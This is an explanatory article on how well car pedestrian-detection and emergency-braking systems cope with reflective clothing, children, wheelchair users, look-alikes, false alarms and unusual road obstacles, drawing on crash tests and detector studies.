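### Real safety clothing

Road workers usually wear reflective strips on bright orange or yellow clothing rather than black, and Kidd and Spivey thought the lighter background might not affect the cars' detection in the same way. Later in 2025, the American Automobile Association (AAA) tested real safety clothing for its report *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems*. Engineers drove a 2024 Honda Accord and 2025 versions of the Toyota Camry, Chevrolet Malibu and Tesla Model 3 at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing their path. The dummy wore either its standard clothes or a fluorescent shirt and trousers with retroreflective material that met ANSI Class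 3, the highest US visibility class.

By day, the safety clothing did not worsen detection and sometimes improved it. At night, the results ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, depending on the car, so a bright background does not solve the problem for every system. Old software doesn't explain the failure either, since AAA confirmed with Honda that the 2024 Accord had the company's latest pedestrian system and chose the newest available versions of the other models. With the dummy in standard clothes, these cars avoided it in 60% of night-time runs, whereas the models AAA tested in 2019 never avoided it at night.

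The German motoring club ADAC published a larger test of six cars in October 2026 as *ADAC Studie zeigt gefährliche Sicherheitslücke bei Notbremsassistenten* (2026) ("ADAC study shows dangerous safety gap in emergency braking assistants"). The cars were a Mercedes CLA, Tesla Model Y, BYD Seal, Hyundai Tucson, Dacia Duster and Opel Astra. ADAC based the runs on the night-time tests of Euro NCAP, the European consumer safety programme.

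Hesse (2026) reports in *ADAC-Studie* that all six cars stopped in time for an adult dummy in an ordinary high-visibility vest. When the adult dummy wore standard reflective work clothing, nearly all the cars reacted too late or not at all. All six recognised a child dummy in dark clothes, but nearly all failed when the child dummy wore reflective clothing and carried a school bag. Only the Mercedes recognised a child dummy in reflective clothing that ran out from behind a parked car.

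Both adult outfits have reflective strips, but an ordinary vest has them around the torso, while work clothing often has them around the legs too. Auto24's *ADAC обнаружила, что современные авто "зависают" от светоотражающей одежды* (2026) reports that low-placed reflectors disrupted the systems. That agrees with the Mazda's results in the IIHS test, where the car partly slowed for a reflective jacket but never for strips on the arms and legs.

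The child test is harder to interpret because the clothing and the bag changed together. A school bag changes the outline of a child seen from the side, and many school bags have their own reflectors. Testing the bag with dark clothes, and the reflective clothes without the bag, would show which mattered.

### Why ADAC's results do not rank the cars

ADAC tested each of the six cars at its own reference speed, and Hesse warns that the results are therefore not directly comparable. He doesn't give the speeds or say how ADAC chose them, but the obvious choice would be a speed at which the car reliably stops for a dummy in ordinary clothes.

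A made-up example shows the difficulty. Suppose that two cars normally recognise a pedestrian 1.1 seconds before impact, and that reflective clothing delays both of them by half a second, leaving 0.6 seconds. Both brake at 9 m/s². The time a car needs in order to stop short of the pedestrian, counted in seconds before impact at its original speed, is:

time needed = v / 2a

At 30 km/h this is 0.46 seconds, so the first car stops. At 50 km/h it is 0.77 seconds, so the second car hits the dummy at about 24 km/h. The clothing affected both detectors equally, but only the first car passed. The car that failed could even be the better one if each car's reference speed is the highest at which it can stop for an ordinary dummy.

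The Mercedes may well have the best system of the six, but passing at its own reference speed doesn't prove it. Knowing the speeds for all six cars would help, because the case for ranking the Mercedes first would be much stronger if, say, it passed at the highest one.

Testing each car at its own speed is useful for comparing how that car responds to different outfits. If it stops for one outfit and hits the dummy in another at the same speed, the clothing is the likely cause. The IIHS test used one speed for every car, which made the cars comparable, but the Honda failed on the unlit road whatever the dummy wore. A full test would first find a speed at which each car stops for plain clothes, then repeat the outfits at the same several speeds for every car.

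### Should people still wear it?

Neither group of testers tells pedestrians to stop wearing reflective clothing. Hesse notes it makes people much more visible to human drivers, and in Streetsblog's *alarming report shows that two auto braking systems cant see people* (2025), Kidd said governments should keep recommending it. AEB is a backup for when a driver fails to react, and reflective clothing makes that less likely.

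AEB's current performance strengthens this advice. IIHS found that pedestrian AEB reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads, so a pedestrian who loses the benefit of the system there loses little for now. That loss will grow as night-time braking improves, and it would be far greater with a driverless car, which has no driver for the clothing to alert.

### What could be going wrong

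ADAC suspects that the sensors are adequate but the software misclassifies the people. Kidd and Spivey conclude that either the hardware is insufficient or the algorithms are "too brittle to cope with variations in the appearance of pedestrians". Neither view explains what about the clothing causes the trouble.

One possible explanation is glare. A camera can record only a limited range of brightness in a single exposure, and a strip that returns the headlight beam may exceed it. The strip then appears as a featureless white patch, which can spill into the surrounding pixels. If the camera shortens its exposure to compensate, the rest of the body looks even darker. Glare would explain why AAA found harm only at night, and why the Honda slowed for white cloth but not for reflective material. It also fits the report about low-placed reflectors, since low beams point downwards and light the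 legs more strongly than the chest. The Mazda's results count against glare, because the car slowed by more than half for the jacket but not at all for the strips, which had much less reflective surface.

Kidd and Spivey suggest another explanation, that the systems registered the strips on black clothing as a segmented form instead of a complete human one. On a dark road, black cloth blends into the background and leaves separate bright bars, which may not match the connected head, body and legs that a detector has learned to recognize. People can still recognize a pedestrian from how the bars move, but a detector that processes one frame at a time can't use movement. This explanation would account for the Mazda's response to the jacket, which leaves the torso in one piece, and for all six ADAC cars stopping for the vest. It fits less well with AAA's fluorescent shirt and trousers, which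 should have filled the gaps between the strips. However, the cloth is much dimmer than the strips in a headlight beam, so a camera may still record mainly the strips.

The systems might also mistake the person for a road sign or a piece of roadside equipment. Koopman links this kind of mistake to the trouble his team's early perception system had with yellow clothing. With no yellow raincoats in its fair-weather training data, a system can learn to classify anything yellow as a road sign, because yellow predicts a sign in that data.

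Yellow cloth alone is probably not the problem in the newer cars, because AAA found no harm by day, when the cloth also looks yellow, and ADAC's cars all stopped for the vest. But a detector could learn the same kind of shortcut from brightness. In night-time training images, the brightest reflections presumably come mostly from signs, marker posts, traffic cones and number plates, so the detector might take a pair of shining bands near the ground for a marker post instead of someone's shins. That would be the kind of classification error ADAC suspects, although a broken outline could also cause one.

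### Sensors or software

In the IIHS test, the two cars that failed, the Honda and the Mazda, had radar, while the Subaru's EyeSight system relies on a pair of cameras. Strips that reflect visible light should make little difference to a radar echo, so the radar in both cars probably registered something in the road, but the software did not brake for it. Many AEB systems brake only if the camera confirms what the radar has found, because radar alone produces too many false alarms. If these two systems worked that way, the radar could not make up for the camera's failure to recognise a person.

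A pair of cameras can measure the distance to an object by comparing two views of it, even if the software can't identify the object. This may be why the Subaru coped so well, but that is only a guess. The three makers' software also differs in ways that the test could not isolate, and one Subaru provides little evidence about such cameras in general.

According to Auto24, ADAC's experts believe software updates could improve cars already on the road. An update would work if the camera images still show a recognisable person, and might work for glare if the software can adjust the exposure. It would not work if the camera can't capture the reflective strips and the dark body together at any setting. The Mercedes shows that a production car can handle at least some of this clothing, but that doesn't establish whether the other five could do so with their existing cameras.

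### A comparison that would separate the causes

Testers could learn a lot by changing one property of the clothing at a time. They should start from a speed and a level of street lighting at which the car reliably stops for a dummy in plain black, as the Honda on the unlit road did not. Glare and a broken outline then lead to opposite predictions for two of the outfits:

| Outfit | If glare is the cause | If a broken outline is the cause |
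|---|---|---|
| Plain black | Car stops | Car stops |
| Black with retroreflective strips on the limbs | Car fails | Car fails |
| Black with matt white strips in the same places | Car stops | Car fails |
| Black with one retroreflective panel on the chest, as large as all the strips together | Car fails | Car stops |

The matt strips keep the pattern but remove most of the brightness, and the chest panel keeps the brightness without the pattern. Because low beams light the chest less than the legs, testers would need to measure the light reaching the camera and adjust the panel until it looked as bright as the reflective strips. The cause of failure might differ between cars. The Honda's failure with both reflective outfits looks more like the result of glare, while the Mazda's looks more like the result of a broken outline.

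Clothing tests alone would not show whether a car had mistaken the dummy for a sign or a post, because a chest panel might itself resemble a sign. Engineers also need the detector's output from the failed runs. A box around the dummy labelled "traffic sign" would confirm the mistake. A correct "person" box with a low confidence score would suggest that the detection threshold was the problem. If there was no box, the cause was more likely to be glare or the outline.

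Engineers could also save the raw camera images and run a different detector on them. If it found the dummy, the camera had captured enough information and the fault would lie in the car's software. If neither the second detector nor a human viewer could make out a person, the camera or its exposure settings would be the more likely cause. Carmakers can easily do this with their own systems. Outside testers usually can't access the images or the detector's output, so they rely on comparing results for different outfits.

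Kidd and Spivey also want testing organisations to vary what their dummies wear. They worry that current standards, which specify how a dummy must appear to a car's sensors, encourage carmakers to design narrowly for that appearance. Adding a single reflective outfit would catch the failures described here, but carmakers could then tune their systems to that outfit too. Testers would make this harder by choosing from a larger set of outfits and not announcing the choice in advance.

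## Children, wheelchair users and darker-skinned people in detection tests

To find out whether a detector misses some groups of people more often than others, researchers usually label the people in existing street photographs by group and compare the groups' miss rates (100% minus recall).

The best-known comparison of this kind is *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023), published in revised form in 2025 as *Bias Behind the Wheel*. Both versions found that detectors miss far more children than adults, but the original finding that dark-skinned people are at more risk largely disappeared in the revision.

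### Labelling the people in the photographs

Li and colleagues used 8,311 images from three public collections of street scenes. Two people independently labelled each pedestrian as a child or an adult and as male or female, and a third settled disagreements. One of the collections, BDD100k, already had labels for light and dark skin. They kept only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and barely hidden. That left 19,524 adults and 591 children, with skin-tone labels for 2,724 light-skinned and 789 dark-skinned people.

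Li and colleagues then ran eight pretrained detectors, four general-purpose (YOLOX, RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN) and four built for pedestrians (ALFNet, CSP, MGAN and PRNet). They counted a person as detected if the IoU exceeded the usual threshold of 0.5. For each pair of groups, they subtracted one miss rate from the other and tested whether chance could easily explain the difference. They didn't compare false alarms because they had labelled only some of the people in the images, so a box that matched no label could still contain a real person.

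### Two versions, two results on skin tone

In the revised version, the detectors' miss rate averaged 20.14 percentage points higher for children than for adults, close to the 19.67 points in the first version. Even good detectors missed children more often. Faster R-CNN, for example, missed about 5% of adults and 26% of children.

The first version also reported that detectors' miss rates were on average 7.52 percentage points higher for dark-skinned people than for light-skinned people. Nearly all of this gap came from YOLOX and RetinaNet, which had gaps of 31 and 28 points. The other six detectors averaged about 0.2 points. YOLOX and RetinaNet also each missed 306 of the 789 dark-skinned people (38.78%). Two detectors of different design are unlikely to have identical miss rates, so an error in processing their results seems more likely than a real bias.

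The revised figures fit that suspicion. Outside rain, YOLOX missed 4.2% of light-skinned and 3.5% of dark-skinned people. Across all eight detectors, the gap was 0.4 points outside rain, and in rain the detectors missed slightly more light-skinned than dark-skinned people. By then the original claim had spread. The OECD's *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems* (2023), an entry in its AI incident monitor, treats the findings on children and dark-skinned people as a credible risk of harm.

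Later studies don't agree on the direction of any skin-tone gap. Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, tested DETR, a general-purpose detector, on FACET, a photograph collection made for fairness tests. DETR did better on lighter-skinned people, even with equal numbers of images for each skin tone. But when they kept only images in which everyone had the same skin tone, it found darker-skinned people more reliably. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) ran the newer YOLO11 on FACET and found small differences, slightly in favour of darker skin.

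These small gaps don't prove that detectors work equally well for everyone, because people who are hard to see are also hard to label. About 10% of people in FACET lack a skin-tone label, and YOLO11's recall was about 3 points higher for those who have one. If annotators more often leave skin tone unlabeled for dark-skinned people in poor light, the comparison misses the hardest cases and the measured gap is too small.

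### Darkness and contrast

The four pedestrian-specific detectors have the same miss rates for children in both versions of Li and colleagues' study. Averaging their results from the first version gives:

| Group | Missed by day | Missed at night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 29% | 63% |
| Children | 49% | 80% |
| Men | 28% | 58% |
| Women | 28% | 63% |
| Light-skinned people | 49% | 85% |
| Dark-skinned people | 51% | 84% |

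(The skin-tone rows come only from BDD100k, so they are comparable with each other but not with the other rows.)

Darkness greatly increased misses in every group. A gap between men and women appeared at night, while the gap between adults and children narrowed slightly. That narrowing is not reassuring, because missing most adults limits how much higher the miss rate for children can be. Faster R-CNN performed much better in the dark, but its gap between adults and children widened from 21 to 31 points, with 10% of adults and 41% of children missed at night.

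Contrast made less difference. In the revised version, the child gap was 18.1 points at the highest of three contrast levels, 21.1 at the middle level and 18.3 at the lowest. The highest level contained only 76 children, so these differences may be due to chance. The skin-tone gap stayed below one point at all three levels, whereas the first version had reported that it grew as contrast fell. Pathiraja and colleagues also found no sign that poor light particularly hurts detection of darker-skinned people. In their tests on FACET, lighter-skinned people had an advantage in well-lit images and little or none in dim ones.

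### Why detectors miss more children

Earlier generations of detectors also missed children more often than adults. Brandao (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, found this gap in all 24 of the best-performing methods he compared. He suggested that it arises because training images contain too few children, and because children appear smaller and move in more varied ways.

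Differences in size in the image could alone cause a detector to miss children much more often than adults. Suppose it misses 40% of small figures and 10% of large ones, whatever their age. If 20% of adults and 60% of children appear small, it will miss 16% of adults and 28% of children. Li and colleagues found that children and missed pedestrians both tended to have small bounding boxes, which fits this explanation, but they did not compare children with adults whose boxes were the same size.

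Testers can compare children with adults at the same height in the image or at the same distance from the car. In the street photographs that Feifel and colleagues used, an adult 1.7 metres tall is about 190 pixels tall at 22 metres, and a child of 1.1 metres would be about 123. An adult would look that small at about 34 metres, so comparing the child at 22 metres with the adult at 34 removes the effect of size. If the gap in detection rates then disappears, a sharper camera might fix the problem. If the gap remains, it has another cause, such as body shape or a lack of children in the training data. Comparing both at 22 metres keeps the effect of size and matters more for safety, because the car has to brake within the same distance for either.

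Pathiraja and colleagues came close to the first comparison in CARLA, a driving simulator. They filled a virtual town with one type of pedestrian at a time, keeping weather and surroundings the same. The detector did worse on child figures overall, but the gap disappeared for pedestrians near the car. The test defined "near" by a large bounding box, so it grouped pedestrians by apparent size. It also compared average confidence scores only for pedestrians the detector found, leaving out those it missed. The result supports size as the main cause but doesn't settle the question. Shrinking an adult figure to a child's height in a simulator would separate the effect of size from that of body shape.

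Detectors also miss more pedestrians when their legs are hidden. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors, including versions of YOLOv12, on about 195,000 pedestrians. At a detection threshold of 0.25, the miss rate was on average 21 percentage points higher when a hip, knee or ankle was hidden, 12 points higher when a joint in the arm or shoulder was hidden, and 5 points higher when part of the face or an ear was hidden. A parked car's bonnet that hides only an adult's legs may hide most of a small child. Li and colleagues excluded heavily hidden people, so this probably explains only part of the gap they found, but it would add to the danger on a real street.

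Posture had a smaller effect. The miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people whose legs were together than for people whose legs were apart or bent. Detectors also missed more people seen from the side, as pedestrians crossing in front of a car usually are. Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated the analysis on people taller than 110 pixels and found almost the same gaps, so small figures did not cause them. The gaps depended much more on the threshold. For the largest YOLOv12 model, the gap for leg position was 4.6 points with no threshold and 15.7 at a threshold of 0.75, so gaps from studies with different thresholds are hard to compare.

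A shortage of training examples is a plausible explanation but largely untested. Children make up only 3% of the people whom Li and colleagues labelled by age, and Brandao points out that they are often in school when researchers collect images. To test this, developers would have to train the same detector on more and fewer examples of children while keeping the sizes the same. The gap persisted when Li and colleagues varied the proportion of adults in their test set, but changing the test set doesn't affect what the detectors had learned.

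Labelling error is less likely to explain a 20-point gap, because the two annotators agreed closely on age. Their Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.83 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They could still have made the same mistakes, such as labelling short or distant adults as children, which would mix the effects of age and size.

### Twenty children in the rain

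Li and colleagues report that three of the four pedestrian-specific detectors no longer showed a significant age gap in rain, and suggest that rain may reduce bias. However, PRNet's gap was slightly larger in rain (21.7 points) than in other weather (20.4), and lost significance because the rain subset was so small.

The published percentages imply that the rain slice held 20 children and 617 adults. PRNet missed 15 of the children (75%) and 329 of the adults (53.3%). Together that is 344 of 637 people, or 54%. If PRNet really missed both groups equally often, the typical chance difference between the two rates, called the standard error, would be:

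√[0.54 × 0.46 × (1/20 + 1/617)] ≈ 0.113, or 11.3 points

The usual threshold for significance is 1.96 times this figure, or 22.2 points. PRNet's gap fell just short, and one more missed child would have made it significant. The data are consistent with a true gap anywhere from about zero to 36 points. The other weather had 433 children, enough to make any gap above about 5 points significant.

The 617 adults contribute almost nothing to this uncertainty, so adding more of them would hardly help. Testers would need nearly 400 children in rain to measure a miss rate near 50% to within 5 points either way. They would need more if several of the children were walking together in one photograph, because those cases aren't independent.

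### Wheelchairs, walkers and canes

Most driving datasets either contain no wheelchair users or label them only as pedestrians, so testers can't score detection of wheelchair users separately. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026), a study of traffic signals that adapt to slower pedestrians, found no labels for wheelchair users, older people or children in two widely used video datasets. It instead used the BGVP dataset, which *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* (2022) introduced. BGVP puts everyone with a disability in one class and non-disabled children up to age 16 in another, so it doesn't separate toddlers from adult-sized teenagers.

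*PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026) introduced a more detailed dataset, made by filming volunteers with three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes in a Montreal car park. After retraining on these images, the YOLOX detector scored 88.9 out of 100 in average precision for people wheeling themselves, 66.2 for pedestrians without aids and 16.2 for cane users. Detectors often confused cane users with other pedestrians, which seems to explain most of the low cane score. This mislabelling matters mainly if the planning software then predicts that the person will walk faster than they can.

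The wheelchair score shows that a detector can learn the shape, but it is weak evidence of how a car would perform in traffic. The training and test images came from the same car park on the same day, and the camera was on a pole 4 metres high. The volunteers were graduate students who did not normally use mobility aids. Real wheelchairs are often customised, and Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) collected 467 test images to cover more of that variety in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*. Their models identify the type of wheelchair but do not find its user on a road.

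A more useful test would run an ordinary driving detector on real wheelchair users and count how often it finds a person at braking distance. Testers should also check whether the label stays the same from frame to frame. Liu and colleagues' detectors often confused wheelchair users with walker users. Software that erased its tracking history whenever the label changed, as Uber's did in Tempe, could lose the person's path.

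### People lying down or in costume

There is even less data on people lying in the road or wearing costumes, and the usual size filters would remove some of it. At 22 metres, someone lying across the road with a body 30 centimetres high is about 34 pixels tall, so Li and colleagues' 50-pixel minimum would exclude them. For people on the ground, testers should set the minimum by distance or by the area of the bounding box.

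Because such images are rare, researchers search for them or make them. Huang (2017), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, collected photographs of dangerous situations, such as children playing in the street, and added scenes from a game engine. A separate model selected the most realistic artificial scenes for training. According to *Diffusion Dataset Generation* (2023), combining the real and artificial images reduced the miss rate by 24% compared with earlier training. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *X-World*, simulated pedestrians who use wheelchairs and canes.

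A detector may miss an artificial person because the image looks fake, as Zlotnikov and colleagues' comparison of pasted and real photographs suggests. Testers can check this by using the same method to add an ordinary walking adult at the same place and size. If the detector misses that adult too, the image may be at fault. To test costumes, they could photograph a volunteer in the same spot with and without the costume, which keeps distance and light constant and needs no artificial images.

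## Things that look like people and objects that fit no class

Mannequins are not on any driving system's fixed list of classes, but a detector will probably report a shop mannequin as a person because it looks so much like one. The detector will probably ignore a mattress lying in the road, because it resembles nothing on the list. Testers use look-alikes to measure how often a detector reports people who aren't there, and objects unlike anything on the list to measure how often it misses real obstacles.

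### Posters, statues and reflections

Pedestrian datasets differ in how they score the detection of a person on a poster. For *CityPersons*, Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017) asked annotators to search each image for posters, statues, mannequins and reflections of people and mark them as "ignore regions". A detection there counts neither for nor against the detector. In *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018) gave depictions and reflections of people a separate class and counted every detection of them as a false alarm.

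The choice of rule matters most at high detection thresholds. Suppose a detector makes 100 false alarms in 1,000 images, 20 of them on posters and reflections. Its rate is 0.10 per image under the EuroCity rule and 0.08 under the CityPersons rule. If a higher threshold leaves 20 false alarms, 10 of them on posters and reflections, the rates are 0.02 and 0.01, a twofold difference. Braun and colleagues found that as they raised the threshold on their best detector, depictions and reflections made up a growing share of its false alarms, because the detector gave many of them high confidence scores. A braking system needs a very low false-alarm rate, which calls for a high threshold, and these are the errors most likely to remain at that threshold.

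Researchers often compare detectors by their miss rates at a fixed number of false alarms per image. If detections of look-alikes are ignored instead of counted as false alarms, a detector can use a lower threshold, which reduces its reported miss rate. Ignoring look-alikes can also affect training. Zhang and colleagues kept ignore regions out of the background examples, so their detector never learned from those regions that a poster is not a person.

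Labelling mistakes make the score even less reliable. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, shows posters and reflections on car bodies that annotators had labelled as distant groups of people. Braun and colleagues found that 230 of the detector's apparent false alarms were real people whom annotators had missed, or 6% by a rough calculation at the threshold they examined. Their scoring also ignores people who are sitting or lying down, so a detector could miss everyone lying in the road and its score would not drop.

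It isn't obvious that a car should ignore every mannequin. Track tests use pedestrian dummies, so a car that perfectly distinguished dummies from people might fail those tests. A mannequin standing in the lane is also worth braking for. The harmless look-alikes are flat, behind glass or away from the road, but a detector that works on single images has little information about depth.

### Projected figures

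In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi and colleagues exploited this lack of depth information by briefly projecting flat images of pedestrians and road signs into real surroundings. Driver-assistance systems treated the images as real objects. *Ghost Attack* (2026), which applies a similar idea to face recognition, argues that sharper cameras can make such tricks more effective unless the system defends against them.

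Projecting an image of a pedestrian to fool a detector exploits something the detector does correctly, because it was trained to find human shapes. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) makes this point about projected lane markings, contrasting them with attacks that change an image's pixels in ways people can't see. Some versions don't need a projector. *bAdvertisement* (2022) described how someone could hide a road sign inside a printed advertisement.

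Lidar should show that a projected figure is only an image, because it would measure only the surface the image falls on. But lidar can report objects that don't exist. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), researchers used mirrors to create a false obstacle in the lidar data of a self-driving test car with a safety driver on board. The planning software consistently treated the obstacle as real, and the car braked.

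Comparing sensors helps because a trick that fools one may not fool the other. But many AEB systems brake only when both sensors detect an obstacle, so they will not brake for a person whom either sensor misses.

### What needless braking costs

Two investigations by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, show how much harm false alarms can do. Neither attributes the false alarms to look-alikes, so they are evidence about needless braking in general.

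The milder case involved Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y. NHTSA opened its investigation after 354 complaints, according to its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022). Its closing report, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), covers 695,000 cars. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. They usually overrode the braking with the accelerator, and NHTSA identified no collisions. Some of the data were consistent with the timing of Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla changed the software in early 2022, and incidents fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. NHTSA closed the case in June 2026 but noted that closing it did not rule out a defect.

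The Honda case was more serious. NHTSA opened its investigation with *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022), citing 278 complaints about Accords and CR-Vs. By April 2024, it had reports of 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related. CBT News, a trade outlet, gives a total of 2,876 reports and says about 3 million vehicles are under investigation. Honda suggested that some customers had misunderstood the system. Many owners complained that dealers could not reproduce the problem or called it normal. In *Product Update* (July 2026), Erik Blank, who manages recalls at American Honda, announced a software update and attributed unexpected slowing to "software programming issues".

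The difference in harm is probably related to the type of braking. Honda's reports involved AEB, which can brake very hard and leave a following driver little time to react. Tesla's reports involved cruise control and other driving assistance, which NHTSA treated as separate from AEB.

### Why one error in 100,000 frames is too many

A false-alarm rate that looks tiny for each frame can be intolerable in a car. The camera that Braun and colleagues used recorded 20 frames per second, or 72,000 per hour. Suppose the software wrongly reports a person in the car's path in one frame out of every 100,000, and the car brakes each time:

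72,000 / 100,000 = 0.72 needless brakings per hour

That is one every 83 minutes, or 216 a year for someone who drives 300 hours. Reducing this to one a year would require an error rate of one frame in 21.6 million. Pedestrian benchmarks commonly score detectors at between 0.01 and 1 false alarm per image. Even 0.01 would mean 720 false alarms per hour, although most would be outside the car's path and the planning software could ignore them.

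Real emergencies are rare, which makes the comparison worse. Suppose one occurs every 1,500 hours, or once in five years of driving, and the car responds correctly to 90% of them. Over 1,500 hours, it would brake needlessly 1,080 times and make an average of 0.9 justified emergency stops. Only about one braking in 1,200 would be justified, and raising recall to 100% would hardly change that. For this reason, Braun and colleagues wrote that a driver-assistance system could work while detecting only about 90% of people, provided that its false-alarm rate was "essentially zero". A car without a driver to deal with the other 10% also needs much higher recall.

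These calculations treat each bad frame as a separate event, but errors come in runs. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) points out that an unusual region in one frame is likely to appear in the next. If each run of false reports lasts ten frames, the 1,080 bad frames cause only 108 needless stops or slowdowns.

Developers can filter out brief errors by making the car wait for several detections in a row. If errors were independent, the chance of an error in each of three given frames would be one in 10¹⁵. Waiting for two more frames takes 0.1 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres. However, this filter does little against a poster, which may look like a person in every frame. A test with look-alikes should therefore count how often the complete system brakes when run on video, as well as the false boxes in still images.

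### Collecting objects that nobody listed

Failing to detect an object that fits no class can also be deadly. *Detecting Unexpected Obstacles for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) cites US reports that lost cargo kills about 150 people a year. To test detection of such hazards, researchers have either placed unusual objects on roads or searched for them in existing recordings.

Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016) took the first approach in *Lost and Found*, labelling more than 2,000 pairs of stereo images pixel by pixel. According to *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023), they recorded 42 kinds of object, including animals and toys, around Stuttgart in places such as housing areas and car parks. The labels cover only objects in the central area ahead of the car. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020) gives the example of a wooden pallet, which is an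 obstacle in front of the car but background when it leans against a wall. Its evaluation therefore scores only the open road, so that correctly detecting a pallet against a wall does not count as a false alarm.

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) separates two easily confused tasks. In the first, the model must mark any object of a kind absent from its training data. In the second, the obstacle task, it must mark every object on the road ahead, familiar or not. The obstacle task is closer to what a car needs, because an ordinary dustbin in the lane is as dangerous as an unfamiliar object of the same size.

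Both datasets support scoring by pixels, which gives large objects more weight. If a fridge covers 10,000 pixels and a brick covers 400, a model that marks all of the fridge and none of the brick finds 96% of the obstacle pixels but only half the obstacles. Testers should therefore also report how many separate objects the model found, grouped by size and distance.

For *CODA*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) searched real driving recordings for objects that were in or near the car's path and either belonged to no common class or were unusual examples of one. Most of their scenes came from ONCE, a collection of one million. Their software narrowed these down in four steps:

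1. It removed lidar points at ground level and grouped the rest into objects.
2. It drew a box around each object in the camera image.
3. It discarded boxes that mostly contained background, such as buildings and trees.
4. It discarded boxes that matched common road users found by an existing detector.

This removed about 90% of the scenes. People then checked the rest and kept 1,057, or roughly one in a thousand of the original scenes. With scenes from two other collections, CODA contains 1,500 scenes and 5,937 labelled objects in 34 classes. More than 90% of the objects fall outside the usual classes of road users, and most are traffic cones and barriers.

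### What the 2022 CODA scores mean

Li and colleagues measured recall but not precision because they had labelled only the unusual objects. Under a precision score, correct detections of ordinary cars would have counted as false alarms. For the main score they accepted a box of any class, so a detector that labelled a dog as a pedestrian was still counted as finding it.

The best detector scored 12.8%, compared with 40.4% on ordinary images from its training collection. The score averages recall over a range of overlap requirements, some very strict, so it doesn't mean that the detector missed 87.2% of the objects. At the usual IoU threshold of 0.5, the detector found 23.2% of them, which is still poor.

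The way Li and colleagues built CODA also made it hard. Their fourth step removed common road users that a detector had already found, which favoured objects that similar detectors miss. On the ONCE scenes alone, the best detector's score fell to 10.2%. CODA is useful for finding failures, but its recall figures don't measure the share of obstacles a car would miss on an ordinary drive.

Li and colleagues also tested ORE, an "open-world" detector designed to report unfamiliar objects as "unknown". It found only 7.6% of objects outside the common classes at an IoU of 0.5. These results are for 2022 detectors, and several later detectors take a different approach.

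### Describing an obstacle in words

An open-vocabulary detector draws boxes around whatever matches a written description, so developers can ask for "object on the street" without training a class for every possible object. Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, tested several on 179 images from Lost and Found. Each image contained one labelled object of at least 3,000 pixels. At a detection threshold of 0.1, the results for two of the detectors were:

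| Description | Grounding DINO: objects found | Grounding DINO: false alarms per image | YOLO-World: objects found | YOLO-World: false alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "object" | 86% | 10.5 | 12% | 0 |
| "object on the street" | 91% | 11.4 | 74% | 1.1 |
| "obstacle on the street" | 66% | 8.7 | 5% | under 0.1 |
| "something on the street" | 56% | 13.4 | 22% | 0.4 |

Faster R-CNN, a detector with a fixed class list, had a recall of 21%. Open-vocabulary detectors can do much better, but changing "object" to "obstacle" in the prompt cut YOLO-World's recall from 74% to 5%. Developers should choose the wording on one set of images and test it on another. Reporting only the wording that scores best on the test images overstates how well the detector works.

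The false alarms are harder to judge because many of the extra boxes may be correct. A parked car is an object, and some other objects in these images have no label. The test also left out small objects, which are harder to find.

The review *Object Detection with Multimodal Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that Grounding DINO reached an average precision of 48.3 out of 100 on the obstacle part of SegmentMeIfYouCan, well above standard YOLO detectors. This agrees with the advantage in Lost and Found, but a score this low still allows many errors.

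Mütze and colleagues also looked for blind spots by using an image generator to add objects at random places on the road, making 2,000 versions of each street scene. Grounding DINO repeatedly missed objects in some areas and found them in others, and the weak areas differed between scenes. The pattern remained when every added object was a robot. Generated objects may look less realistic in some places than in others, so confirming the blind spots would require real objects. Even so, testers should move an obstacle around the lane before concluding that a detector can find it.

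### Asking a model whether the scene is dangerous

Vision-language models process images and text together, and some can assess a whole scene instead of finding one object. *Vision and Language* (2026) uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a phrase, to compare each camera frame with "hazard on the road". The paper tests this method on about 200 videos of unexpected hazards, such as a deer crossing or a pedestrian falling into the road. The method doesn't need a label for each hazard, but it produces only one score for the whole frame, which doesn't give the planning software the hazard's location.

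*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines CLIP with a map of the road surface to adjust another model's scores for unfamiliar regions, without retraining that model. The method gives a location, which a car would need to steer around an obstacle.

*Observe Before You Alert* (2026) describes a model trained specifically to warn drivers. It gave an alert before the crash in 88.9% of 2,211 simulated collisions, on average 7.3 seconds ahead. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small general-purpose model without this training, rarely gave an alert. But every clip ended in a collision, so a system that always sounded the alarm would have scored 100%. Judging whether drivers would tolerate the alerts would require testing the model on a large number of ordinary drives as well.

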